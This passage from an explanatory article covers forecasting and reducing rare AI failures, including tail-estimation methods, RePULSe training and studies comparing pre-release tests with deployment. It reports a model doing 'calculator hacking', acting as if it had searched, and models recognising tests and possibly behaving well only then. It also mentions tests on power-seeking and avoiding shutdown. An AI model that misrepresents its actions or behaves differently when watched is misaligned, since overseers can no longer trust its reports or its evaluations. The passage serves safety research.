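| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
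| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 evaluation prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72 percent of the Gumbel-tail forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest probability 34 percent of the time. The log-normal method did so 72 percent of the time, usually by a larger margin.

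A smaller experiment sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of measuring one fixed reply. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten. In another experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying themselves elsewhere. Forecasts of how often a system prompt led to the misaligned answer were off by an average of 1.05 powers of ten with the Gumbel-tail method and 4.10 with the log-normal method.

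These forecasts assume that the prompts in evaluation and deployment come from the same distribution. Even then, the evaluation set may not contain the most dangerous kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the Gumbel-tail method on toxic prompts from real chatbot users, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

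They prove that random variation in the evaluation set usually makes the forecast too high, while leaving out a kind of dangerous prompt makes it too low. This may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. All their prompts for a given substance came from the same instruction to a language model, so they were probably less varied than prompts from real users.

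Schwarzer and Niekum also tested an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping into traps. About 0.15 percent of the grid layouts contained many traps. An evaluation set of 96 layouts usually had none of these, while a deployment set of 1,920 had about three, so a line fitted to the ordinary layouts underestimated the risk.

One remedy is to train the agent to forecast more accurately. In an experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and improved the agent's worst performance, but ordinary training for higher reward reduced the error just as much. The training data contained trap layouts, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for a danger missing from the data.

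### Training on rare failures

Rare failures are also hard to remove by training. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model produces it. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad replies, so training has fewer chances to reduce them further.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to look for such replies. Their method, RePULSe, defines a target distribution in which the probability of a reply is proportional to

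p(reply) · e^(−β · reward)

where p is the current model's probability and β sets how strongly the target favours low rewards. With β = 1, a one-in-a-million reply whose reward is 15 points below that of every other reply would make up about 77 percent of the samples. The second model learns to imitate this distribution, and the main model is then trained to make the sampled replies less likely while still earning reward on its own.

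In a test with replies of only two tokens, the researchers could calculate the exact probability of an offensive reply. With standard methods, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off, while RePULSe lowered it much further with almost the same average reward. In larger tests, with models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, RePULSe generally gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of very bad replies.

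The approach depends on a reward model that recognises the harm. If the original model already behaves well, the second model may also have too few bad replies to learn from. RePULSe looks for rare replies to a given prompt, so it doesn't make a rare prompt appear more often in training. In version B, it would have little effect at the gate unless the training situations included the gate.

### When use differs from testing

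A failure rate measured in tests may not apply in real use. The total error has two parts:

estimate − rate in use = (estimate − rate in tests) + (rate in tests − rate in use)

More test runs reduce the sampling error in the left-hand bracket but do not affect the change of conditions in the right-hand bracket. If engineers test the new policy in version B and then use it in version A, they would measure a ruin rate of 0.0099 percent per run even with unlimited test runs, while the rate in use would be 9.4 percent.

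The KL divergence between these two environments is only about 0.0006 nats per step. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that a small KL divergence between the evaluation and deployment distributions does not limit how much their extremes differ, but a maximum ratio of M between them does, as it does between policies. With M = 20, showing a rate below one in a million in use would take 60 million test runs without a failure. But the engineer must know a great deal about the conditions of use to choose M.

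Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared test results with real use of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They took conversations with an earlier model, replaced its last reply with one from the new model, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Overall, though, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

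The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Sampling error alone could not plausibly explain the gap, since at the actual rate, 100,000 conversations would contain about 35 cases.

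To find the cause of the error, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 in the test system on conversations from the period when it was in use. They concluded that most of the error came from differences between the test system and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the service, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

An agent is harder to test this way because its actions depend on files, networks and other programs. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and used a language model to simulate how the agent's tools would respond. The simulating model had access to the original code and records of past responses. Another model could not reliably tell the simulated sessions from real ones. When the researchers tested the model that had produced the original sessions, it misbehaved at similar rates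 in simulation and in real use.

This is good evidence that simulation can measure fairly common misbehaviour. It is much weaker evidence that simulation can measure the rate of catastrophes, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a million simulated ones, as the researchers acknowledge.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass any number of these tests. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every situation that arises in use at least a small probability, then using low-probability estimation to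 look for catastrophic behaviour. This would reduce the difference between testing and use to a problem of estimating rare events, but someone would still have to construct the distribution.

### Moving the uncertainty into a model

Supporters of shields can reply that a proof makes most of this testing unnecessary. But the proof depends on the shield's model, so the overall guarantee is

P(failure) ≤ P(failure if the model is correct) + P(the model is wrong)

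Even if the proof reduces the middle term to zero, the engineer can't claim a failure probability below one in a million unless they are equally confident in the model.

If that confidence comes from sampling, the rule of three applies again. The robust shields described earlier use up to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. A transition that never appears in 20,000 samples could still have a probability of about 0.00015, which is 1,500 times the gate's per-step probability in version B.

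Engineers can sometimes get better evidence than sampling provides. They can read a program's code to find out what a deletion command does, or remove the agent's permission to run it. Relying on a model's assumptions can then be worthwhile, because a specific claim about a command is easier to check than the agent's behaviour over millions of runs. Uesato and colleagues regard adversarial testing as a way to check the assumptions behind methods that rely on a model. A single violation proves such a model wrong, but a search that finds none is weaker evidence that the model is right.
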